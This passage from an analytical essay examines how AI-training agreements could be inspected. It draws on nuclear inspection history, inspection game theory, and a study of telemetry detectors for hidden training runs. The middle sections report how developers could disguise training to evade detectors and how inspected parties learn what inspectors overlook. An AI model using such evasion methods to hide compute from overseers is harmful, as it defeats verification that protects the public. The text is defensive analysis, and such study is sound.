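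The lost access mattered when the same question came up again. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a second and much longer war. Trump told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Time (2026) reported that his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had written in testimony for a March hearing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. In the version she read aloud, she said that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Both statements may be true, since a country could dig out a tunnel without installing a centrifuge, but they give rather different impressions.

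In June 2025 a government could have waited for inspectors who were already in Iran. By February 2026 it did not know when they would next get into the bombed sites. If s falls from 0.7 to 0.1 in the first example, the loss from waiting is at least 4.5, while the loss from acting is still 2. A first attack can therefore make a second one look more reasonable, even if the evidence of a violation is no stronger. This may not be why the second war began, but the lack of access made the case for waiting for inspectors much weaker.

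It is hard to judge whether the 2025 attacks worked. Early assessments suggested a delay of only months (Davenport 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*). JNS reported a later American estimate that Iran needed 9 to 12 months to build a bomb, up from three to six before the attacks. Two months into the second war, that estimate had hardly changed, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. In October 2026, Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat 2026). This is some evidence of success, but it covers only the places that satellites can see, and they might miss a small enrichment plant in an unknown tunnel.

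In its latest report, of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, and could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but none of the other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions.

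Iran also blames the inspectors. The Jerusalem Post reported in June 2025 that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman had called the IAEA's resolution a pretext for the attack. In November 2026 the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran objected that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. These complaints are convenient for a government that may have something to hide, but a country at risk of further bombing also has a real reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, and inspectors would have to record it.

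### Days to train, months to get in

For a suspected training run, h can be estimated from the length of the run and the inspectors' delay. If an intelligence service discovers the run at a random moment, the time left is equally likely to be anything between zero and the run's full length, so the chance that the run finishes before the delay ends is the delay divided by that length. Discovery probably comes later on average, because analysts need time to notice the activity and argue about it, so the figures below are probably too low.

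The table compares the run times calculated earlier for H100 chips with three inspection delays. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a suspected country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision. Inspectors first saw Iran's plant at Fordow about a month after Western leaders revealed it in 2009. The visit to the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea came nine months after newspapers reported the suspicion.

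| Delay before inspectors enter | 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 chips (3 days) | 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips (29 days) | 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips (290 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, as in the draft treaty | 35% | 3% | Under 1% |
| One month, as at Fordow | Certain to finish | Certain to finish | 10% |
| Nine months, as at Kumchang-ri | Certain to finish | Certain to finish | 93% |

In the first example, waiting made sense only while h was below 0.14. At that limit, the government could accept a delay of six weeks for the longest of these runs, four days for the 29-day run, and about ten hours for the shortest. The draft treaty's one-day rule would be too slow for the shortest run, and the 24 hours start only once the United States and China have both voted for the inspection.

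Nuclear inspectors rarely face such short deadlines. The IAEA tries to check highly enriched uranium about once a month. An AI inspectorate that copied this schedule could miss an entire training run between two visits. Instruments kept on site would work better, because they measure the run as it happens and inspectors don't have to negotiate entry.

The pace of AI development also makes long disputes risky. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A dispute as long as the one over Kumchang-ri would last longer than that lead. They also warn that AI systems may begin to automate AI research, after which capabilities could rise far beyond human level within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for that automation range from 2028 to 2033. If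 something like this happens, a government will be much less willing to spend months negotiating over a suspected site.

However, the end of a training run is a less firm deadline than the table suggests. A developer usually has to test a new model and train it further before using it, and needs many chips to run it for a large number of people. Inspectors who arrive a week after the run ends may still find logs and saved copies, and other countries may still be able to respond. But a violator can also start using a model before the run is complete, and a model saved after 80% of the planned computation may be nearly as capable as the finished one. Both points weaken the comparison with a reactor that has not yet started.

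### Asking for a pause

A pause in training can give the inspectors time to arrive without the need for an attack. In the first example, suppose there is a 40% chance that the run will finish before they arrive. The expected loss is 2.9 from waiting and 2 from acting. If the suspect agrees to a pause that cuts the chance to 5%, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 1.7.

In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including pauses, in rough order of severity. The first is to ask for an explanation. They cite arms control, where a permanent commission of experts from both sides has helped settle misunderstandings and technical breaches before they escalated.

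If the explanation is unsatisfactory, inspectors could investigate the suspicious organisation or building more intensively than would be practical everywhere. They might randomly check more chips or more of the declared work, interview more staff, or assign more analysts and satellites. The IAEA sometimes responds to an anomaly by recounting all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see the expense as an advantage because it gives operators a reason to keep good records and avoid a recount.

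Inspectors could next ask for more access than the agreement normally allows. An automated check that usually reports only "compliant" or "not compliant" could give more detail. People could also examine the declarations, starting with the developer's own employees, who may already be allowed to see them. As a last step, inspectors could read the developer's code, but this would give up the secrecy that the rest of the system exists to protect.

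In an extreme case, the other side could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. Baker and colleagues warn that this would be expensive. In another calculation, they value an hour of H100 time at about $2. At that price, switching off 10,000 chips for ten days would waste $4.8 million, and switching off a million for two weeks would waste about $670 million and disrupt every service that runs on them.

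A pause has a great advantage over an inspection because it reveals almost nothing. Observers could confirm it with a power meter outside the building, because power use at a site that normally draws 14 megawatts should drop to little more than the lighting needs. An innocent company might refuse to show inspectors its code, but it has less reason to refuse a short pause that someone else pays for. Refusing a pause would therefore be somewhat stronger evidence of guilt than refusing an inspection, unless the site runs something that cannot stop, such as a hospital's records or an air defence system.

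Before a data centre is switched off, inspectors should ask the operator to save the state of the work and have someone witness it, because chips lose whatever is in their working memory when the power goes off. Inspectors would also have to watch what leaves the building, since an operator could take the latest copy of the model out on a portable drive. Switching off the declared data centres won't interrupt a training run at a hidden one.

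Chips with a remote off switch would make a pause much quicker to carry out, but they would also let a rival shut down a country's AI systems. Baker and colleagues advise caution with devices that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use.

The last response in the appendix is a partial penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability. The aim is to deter a violator from committing many small breaches, each too doubtful to punish. Suppose a state does ten suspicious things, and inspectors consider each 30% likely to be a violation. If the rules require near certainty, the state faces no penalty. If it receives 30% of the full penalty each time, the total equals three full penalties. But if the inspectors' estimate is accurate, seven out of ten such penalties punish behaviour that broke no rule. A state penalised for innocent anomalies may decide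 that the agreement isn't worth keeping.

Sanctions have a similar problem, and they are slow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes them, along with visa bans and limits on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. These measures might stop a country from buying the hardware for its next project, but they would not stop a training run that ends in three weeks.

While it waits, a government can also prepare to act, for example by finding out where a data centre gets its electricity. It can then still act if the inspectors fail, and the threat may persuade the suspect to admit them. Bush favoured something like this for Syria. But a suspect that notices the preparations may speed up its work or move it to several places, which would raise h and lower s.

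### Sabotage on uncertain evidence

Hendrycks and colleagues base their deterrence scheme on the threat of early sabotage, which may do much less harm than bombing. A hacker might corrupt the training data or damage the cooling system without killing anyone. Acting early also avoids the situation Israel expected in Syria, where waiting would have left only more dangerous ways to act.

In the model, C is small when sabotage has little downside. If C falls from 4 to 1, and the run cannot finish before the inspectors arrive, acting is the better choice when p is above 25%. This is worrying because a government that followed the rule against 20 suspects, each 25% likely to be guilty, would damage about 15 innocent data centres. The model also treats each case separately, but the owners of the 15 would eventually share information about what had happened.

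The attacker first has to be sure of the target. A large data centre may rent chips to hundreds of customers, and an attack on one suspicious project could interrupt all of them. The victim then has to work out what happened, which is difficult because large training runs often break down. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, roughly one every three hours, and most were hardware faults. With so many failures, the victim could overlook sabotage or, during a crisis, mistake an ordinary fault for it. The victim might also blame the wrong country.

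This makes it hard to deter a rival through sabotage. A victim that doesn't realise a rival caused the failure has no new reason to stop, and one that does may retaliate. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges at Natanz around 2009. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 after it had spread to computers outside the plant. Iran replaced the machines and later enriched far more uranium than before.

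Escalation is a greater danger between the United States and China than in either of the bombing cases. Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and their enemies had much stronger air forces. A Chinese official who found American malware in a data centre's cooling system might not know whether it was a limited warning or the start of a wider attack on the power grid. Scher and colleagues also allow for disrupting forbidden AI development "if needed", but as part of an agreement led by both countries. If the two had agreed in advance on what would justify disruption, a third country would have trouble playing them off against each other, but the agreement would help little if one of them was the suspect.

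Even successful sabotage may achieve little if the developer has saved copies of the model. Suppose an attacker destroys a site with 10,000 H100s on the 20th day of a 29-day run. If the developer has a recent copy elsewhere and can find another 10,000 chips, it needs only nine more days to finish. To prevent this, the attacker would have to destroy every copy, or damage the model so subtly that the developer keeps saving bad copies. After the run is complete, bombing the data centre would destroy expensive chips, but the developer would still have the model if it had stored a copy elsewhere.

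## How inspected parties adapt to inspectors

Inspectors would return to the same data centres for years, and both sides would learn from every visit. An operator would learn how long inspectors take to arrive after giving notice, which rooms they ask to see first, what their instruments measure and which oddities they overlook. Inspectors would learn what a normal week at the site looks like, which would help them recognise an unusual one. They would also build up records to check later declarations against, and meet employees who may later want to report something.

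An operator can learn what inspectors will overlook by noting what they do and don't ask about. Suppose it knows only that inspectors will question unexplained power use above some threshold between zero and 1,000 kilowatts. It could leave 500 kilowatts of harmless work out of its declaration, see whether anyone asks, and adjust the amount at each later visit to halve the remaining range. After seven visits it would know the threshold to within about 8 kilowatts. Inspectors can make this much harder by waiting before they raise an anomaly and by sometimes asking about things they already understand.

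### Iraqi concealment, 1991–98

Iraq and UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed it after the Gulf War, had seven years to learn about each other. The first surprise inspections uncovered a great deal of secret nuclear and missile work. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that after 1992, inspectors repeatedly found nothing at places where national intelligence services expected weapons.

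Tucker attributes part of the decline to Iraqi counterintelligence. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened to their radio communications. Iraq also insisted on 15 hours' notice before UN helicopters flew to distant sites, so that it could stand down its air defences. Inspectors named a large block of airspace instead of a destination, but Iraq still got a rough idea of where they were going. Another likely reason the sites were empty is that Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, though nobody outside Iraq could be sure of that in 1996.

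Iraq also learned from what inspectors told it. It tried to work out what the UN already knew and admitted little else, so its declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. In 1991, for example, it declared only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) records that UNSCOM had found evidence of much broader work by 1995, and that Iraq declared in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tonnes. The UN agencies eventually stopped revealing everything they knew, which made it harder for Iraq to tailor its answers.

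Inspectors got better at their work too. Tucker considers people who had served on several inspections particularly valuable, because the evidence at a factory with both civilian and military uses often lay in small details that a newcomer would miss. Analysts at UNSCOM's headquarters looked for inconsistencies in Iraq's claims. Iraq said that only ten scientists had worked on its biological weapons programme before the war, but UNSCOM noticed that hardly anyone seemed to have managed the technical staff. It eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

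Suppliers' records exposed another false story. In 1988 alone, Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, and UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said the rest had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Hospitals also normally buy growth media in packages of up to a kilogram because it spoils soon after opening, while Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

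By 1996, UNSCOM's own analysts were choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections. Tucker writes that expertise on Iraq's weapons had shifted from national intelligence agencies to the UN. This is good evidence that an inspectorate can become less dependent on intelligence services if it stays long enough, although UNSCOM still relied on a borrowed American spy plane for many of its photographs.

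The inspectors sometimes kept mistaken assumptions despite their experience. Many concluded that a plant called Al Hakam could not have made biological weapons because it lacked the safety measures a Western plant would have had. Iraq later admitted to making thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin there.

UNSCOM also took more than four years to discover that Iraq had an organised concealment programme. In June 1995 it was ready to consider closing its missile and chemical investigations and moving to routine monitoring, by its own account in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008). Two months later Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found more than a million pages of documents. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit* reported that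 UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, believed the defection had forced the government to reveal them. When Ekeus met Kamel in Jordan, Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had planted in UNSCOM.

According to the Washington Institute, UNSCOM then shifted effort from visiting suspected weapons sites to investigating how Iraq hid things. For instance, Iraq had claimed that about ten truckloads of missile equipment went to a dry riverbed for destruction in July 1991. UNSCOM discovered that more than 100 vehicles had been there that month and found no sign of destruction until after the vehicles had left.

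UNSCOM suspected that the vehicles had carried off weapons material that Iraq was still hiding. Iraq had deceived the inspectors for so long that they still suspected it of hiding large stocks of weapons years after it had destroyed them.

Inspectors' knowledge of a country also goes out of date. They left Iraq in December 1998, and according to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel warned the following year that a long absence would jeopardise the assessments they had been working from.

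Inspectors of AI training would probably learn more slowly than UNSCOM did. The Security Council imposed UNSCOM on a defeated Iraq, and its successor, UNMOVIC, cautioned that the power to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a model for later inspections. Inspectors at American or Chinese data centres would see less, while the operators could still watch everything the inspectors did.

### Swabs and satellites

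Iran had secretly tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. When IAEA inspectors asked to take swabs there in early 2003, Iran refused, then renovated part of the site before allowing it in August. The swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas, which it had previously denied. Inspectors could not tell from the particles alone what Iran had done, because many of them had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

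Iran may have learned from this. At Lavizan-Shian, another site in Tehran, it demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors took samples in 2004. The inspectors found no nuclear material. Iran said it was returning the land to the city.

A data centre operator could clean up more thoroughly than Iran did at Kalaye, where inspectors' swabs still found uranium particles, because erased logs leave no residue to sample. Inspectors would therefore need copies of earlier records stored where the operator can't reach them.

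Governments adapt to foreign intelligence services as well. In late 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, India, and US officials used the evidence to press India to stop. India did not test, but it had learned what the satellites could detect. When it prepared again in 1998, its engineers avoided the signs that had revealed the earlier preparations, and the tests that May surprised the US government. American analysts had made the surprise easier to achieve by assuming that India's new government wouldn't test, although its leading party had campaigned on acquiring nuclear weapons.

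Tucker writes that Iraq had gained similar knowledge in the 1980s, when the United States shared satellite images with it during its war with Iran. A government that shows a rival or an inspectorate what it knows may therefore see less next time. Revealing it can still be worthwhile, since the American warning to India may have delayed the tests by more than two years.

### Dresher's inspection game

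Inspectors can limit what the other side learns if they are unpredictable, and game theory gives some idea of how much this helps. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who can check only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

In the simplest version of the game, there are two periods, the inspector can inspect once, and the inspected party can commit at most one violation. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the inspected party complies in both periods. The inspected party's score is the negative of the inspector's. The table gives the inspector's payoff for each pair of choices in the first period.

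| | Other side complies at first | Other side cheats at once |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits at once | −1, because the other side can cheat safely in the second period | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0, because a visit in the second period is certain | −1 |

An inspector who always visits in the same period gets −1, because the other side cheats in the other one. Suppose instead that the inspector visits first with probability p. The expected payoff is −p if the other side complies at first, and

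p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

if it cheats at once. These are equal when p = 1/3, and the payoff is then −1/3. At any other p, the other side could choose whichever option leaves the inspector worse off. The inspector should usually wait, because using the only visit early leaves nothing to deter cheating later.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for any number of periods and visits. The table applies it to twelve months with the same payoffs. The last column replaces the fixed quota with a monthly lottery, in which the chance of a visit stays the same whatever happened in earlier months.

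| Visits in 12 months | Chance of a visit in the first month, fixed quota | Inspector's payoff, fixed quota | Inspector's payoff, lottery with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −0.85 | −0.83 |
| 2 | 15% | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 22% | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| 6 | 41% | −0.18 | 0 |
| 9 | 49% | −0.01 | 0 |

Extra visits help a lot up to about six a year and very little after nine. Scheduling visits by lottery works better than a fixed annual quota, because a visit in March doesn't make another in April less likely. Under New START's quota of 18 inspections a year, each country knew after the eighteenth that no more would come until the next year. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device to decide when they happen, but an inspectorate would sometimes draw more visits than it had staff for.

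If the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained, the inspector doesn't need to know how many violations the other side is planning or whether it has already got away with one. Von Stengel proves that the best inspection schedule is then the same in every case.

An inspector can announce the odds of a visit and still keep the visit unpredictable by letting a roulette wheel decide. The mathematician Michael Maschler, who extended Dresher's game in the 1960s, found that inspectors can do better this way. This matters when catching a violation also hurts the inspector, perhaps because it wrecks the agreement. Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 when it catches a violation in the two-period game. If it doesn't commit to odds in advance, the other side cheats at once two-thirds of the time. The other side also cheats later if it waited and the visit has already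 happened, which brings the total chance of a violation to 78%.

If the inspector publicly commits to a one in three chance of an early visit, the other side gains nothing by cheating at once instead of waiting, and a slightly higher chance would make waiting better. The other side then waits, and cheats only if the early visit takes place, so the chance of a violation falls to 33%. The commitment has to be believable, because an inspector who expects the other side to comply will be tempted to save the visit for later.

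The game assumes that the inspected party learns of each inspection as it happens. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, states this explicitly for a version with a smuggler and a customs inspector. An operator will always notice a visit from inspectors, but it need not know which hours of a power meter's recordings they have examined. Recordings can therefore leave it uncertain about when it has been inspected, which visits can't do.

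Dresher also pointed out that the inspected side may tamper with the pool the inspector samples from. Even a perfectly random choice among declared data centres gives no protection against one missing from the list.

The game also assumes that a visit always catches a violation in progress. If visits catch only 60% of violations, the inspector's payoff in the two-period game falls from −0.33 to −0.45. If they catch fewer than 50%, a violator with these payoffs would gain on average even if inspectors came every time. A heavier penalty would lower that threshold, but an operator who learns to beat the instruments can still make a well-designed inspection schedule useless.

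### Five rounds of hidden training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well a detector works against someone who keeps studying it. They taught software to distinguish training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings don't reveal the model or its data. In 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, the software was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.1% of permitted work.

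Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evader and inspector for five rounds. In each round they invented new ways to disguise training, measured how often the existing detector caught them, and retrained it on those disguises. The retrained detector always caught disguises that had been included in its retraining. To test it on unfamiliar ones, they left one family of disguises out of the retraining at a time and measured how often the detector caught that family. The ranges in the table cover the different disguises in each round.

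| Round | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining, unfamiliar disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | At least 99.6% |
| 5, evader has the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The detector got steadily better at recognising unfamiliar disguises over the first four rounds. In the fifth, the evader could study the detector's inner workings, and the best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. Retraining helped but did not restore detection to its fourth-round level.

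Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has a structural advantage. Training a model on a given amount of data takes about three times as much computation as running the finished model on the same data. An evader can spread out or reduce this computation, but can't train the model without it.

A real inspectorate would have a harder time than the defender in this experiment. Rahman and Tajdari always knew which runs were disguised, so they had examples for retraining. Outside a laboratory, a disguise that works raises no alarm and so provides no example. An inspectorate could retrain only on disguises it had caught or thought of itself, so it would need staff whose job is to invent them. Until it retrained on a disguise, the detection rates before retraining would apply. A violator with 10,000 H100s needs a disguise to work for only 29 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP.

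The results for several chips are encouraging because large training runs need thousands of chips. But Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together, and they tried these disguises only in the fourth round, before the evader had the detector. After the fifth round, only one disguise still escaped detection more than half the time. It was a kind of fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model) that takes little compute. This matters less for an agreement that limits only large training runs than for one that also restricts changes to existing models.

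All these figures assume that nobody can falsify the readings. An operator in full control of its chips could report false ones, and Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this would take protected hardware. Sensors clamped around a chip's power cables don't depend on the chip's own reports. False alarms would also need attention. At a site with 10,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of 3.1% would leave about 300 chips wrongly flagged at any moment.

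### Would secret detectors help?

Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. Under a treaty, it might be normal for the inspected party to have access to the detector. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices that inspectors use, and few governments would let a sealed foreign device into their data centres without taking a similar one apart.

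A secret detector would probably work better at first, because an evader would have to guess what it detects. But an accused government couldn't check whether an alarm was mistaken or fabricated, and other countries would have to take the inspectorate's word. The host would also reasonably worry about what else the detector contained, since American intelligence eavesdropped through UNSCOM's cameras.

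Secrecy can also mislead the inspectors. If somebody steals the detector unnoticed, the inspectors will keep trusting detection rates that no longer apply. Rahman and Tajdari have instead invited other researchers to beat their detector and publish how they did it, expecting this to make the detector more robust.

A better arrangement might be to let both sides examine every detector but keep secret which one inspectors will use next, and when. Suppose there are five detectors and a violator can adapt its disguise to two of them, so that those two catch it 10% of the time and the other three catch it 90% of the time. A detector chosen at random would catch it 58% of the time, and three independent checks, each with a randomly chosen detector, would catch it about 93% of the time. The inspectors could draw lots in front of witnesses after the period they want to check has ended, so the host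 could see that nobody had rigged the choice.

Using several detectors works only if they measure different things. A meter on a cable, a thermometer and a chip's own power readings may all miss training that uses unusually little power. Network measurements or an interview with an engineer would be a more independent check.

Random visits have a similar limit, because they surprise an operator only if it can't clean up between the notice and the inspectors' arrival. It would therefore be better to record continuously and choose at random which recordings to study.

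### When inspectors fall behind

Inspectors' knowledge can become outdated even if nobody deceives them. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that can be trained in a month on 10,000 H100s would need about 310 of them to be trained in the same time five years later. Inspectors who had learned to recognise a 14-megawatt site would have to look for one of less than half a megawatt.

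The treaty's limit on computing should ideally fall too, as Baker notes. Lowering it would be politically difficult, since every reduction would bring more companies under inspection and governments could refuse to agree. A treaty could schedule reductions in advance and require a vote to cancel one, so that a single government couldn't block a reduction by doing nothing.

An inspectorate would also lose people who know its sites, and not only because AI companies pay more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the chemical weapons inspectorate's seven-year limit on employment already causes a brain drain. With steady hiring, such a limit alone forces out about a seventh of the staff each year. If a quarter left each year, only 42% of the inspectors who first recorded a data centre would still work for the inspectorate after three years. UNSCOM relied on permanent staff at its headquarters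 to preserve what the visiting teams had learned.

A former inspector may go to work for a developer that the inspectorate monitors, bringing knowledge of how the detectors work and what inspectors tend to overlook. The developer would then be close to the evader's position in the fifth round, without having stolen anything. The inspectorate could require a waiting period before its staff take such jobs, and could change its detectors when somebody leaves. A long waiting period would make it even harder to recruit engineers, unless the inspectorate paid them for it.

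Inspectors who stay a long time may become too close to the people they inspect. They share a canteen with the operator's staff, depend on them for help and may hope to work with them later. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supplied international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Familiarity could explain this, though some factories may have fixed their problems between audits. The risk may be greater for evaluators who work inside AI companies at the companies' invitation, as Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed.

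Moving inspectors between sites would reduce this risk but waste some of the detailed knowledge that made UNSCOM's veterans useful. An inspectorate could pair a veteran with a newcomer on each visit and send a separate team to repeat a random sample of inspections.

The rules themselves may change too slowly. Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, but the IAEA did not adopt the Additional Protocol until 1997. In six years, AI would go through three to twelve of the development cycles that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all replaced weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. He recommends starting AI verification with a limited system whose powers can expand quickly.

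A flexible treaty could specify what inspectors must be able to find out and leave the choice of instruments to a technical body. Governments might hesitate to sign it, because they would be agreeing to inspections they couldn't foresee. New chips may not always require new methods. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their detector on eight of their nine kinds of chip, it correctly classified more than 99% of the work on the ninth. But all nine came from Nvidia, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on the Huawei chips that inspectors would increasingly find in China.
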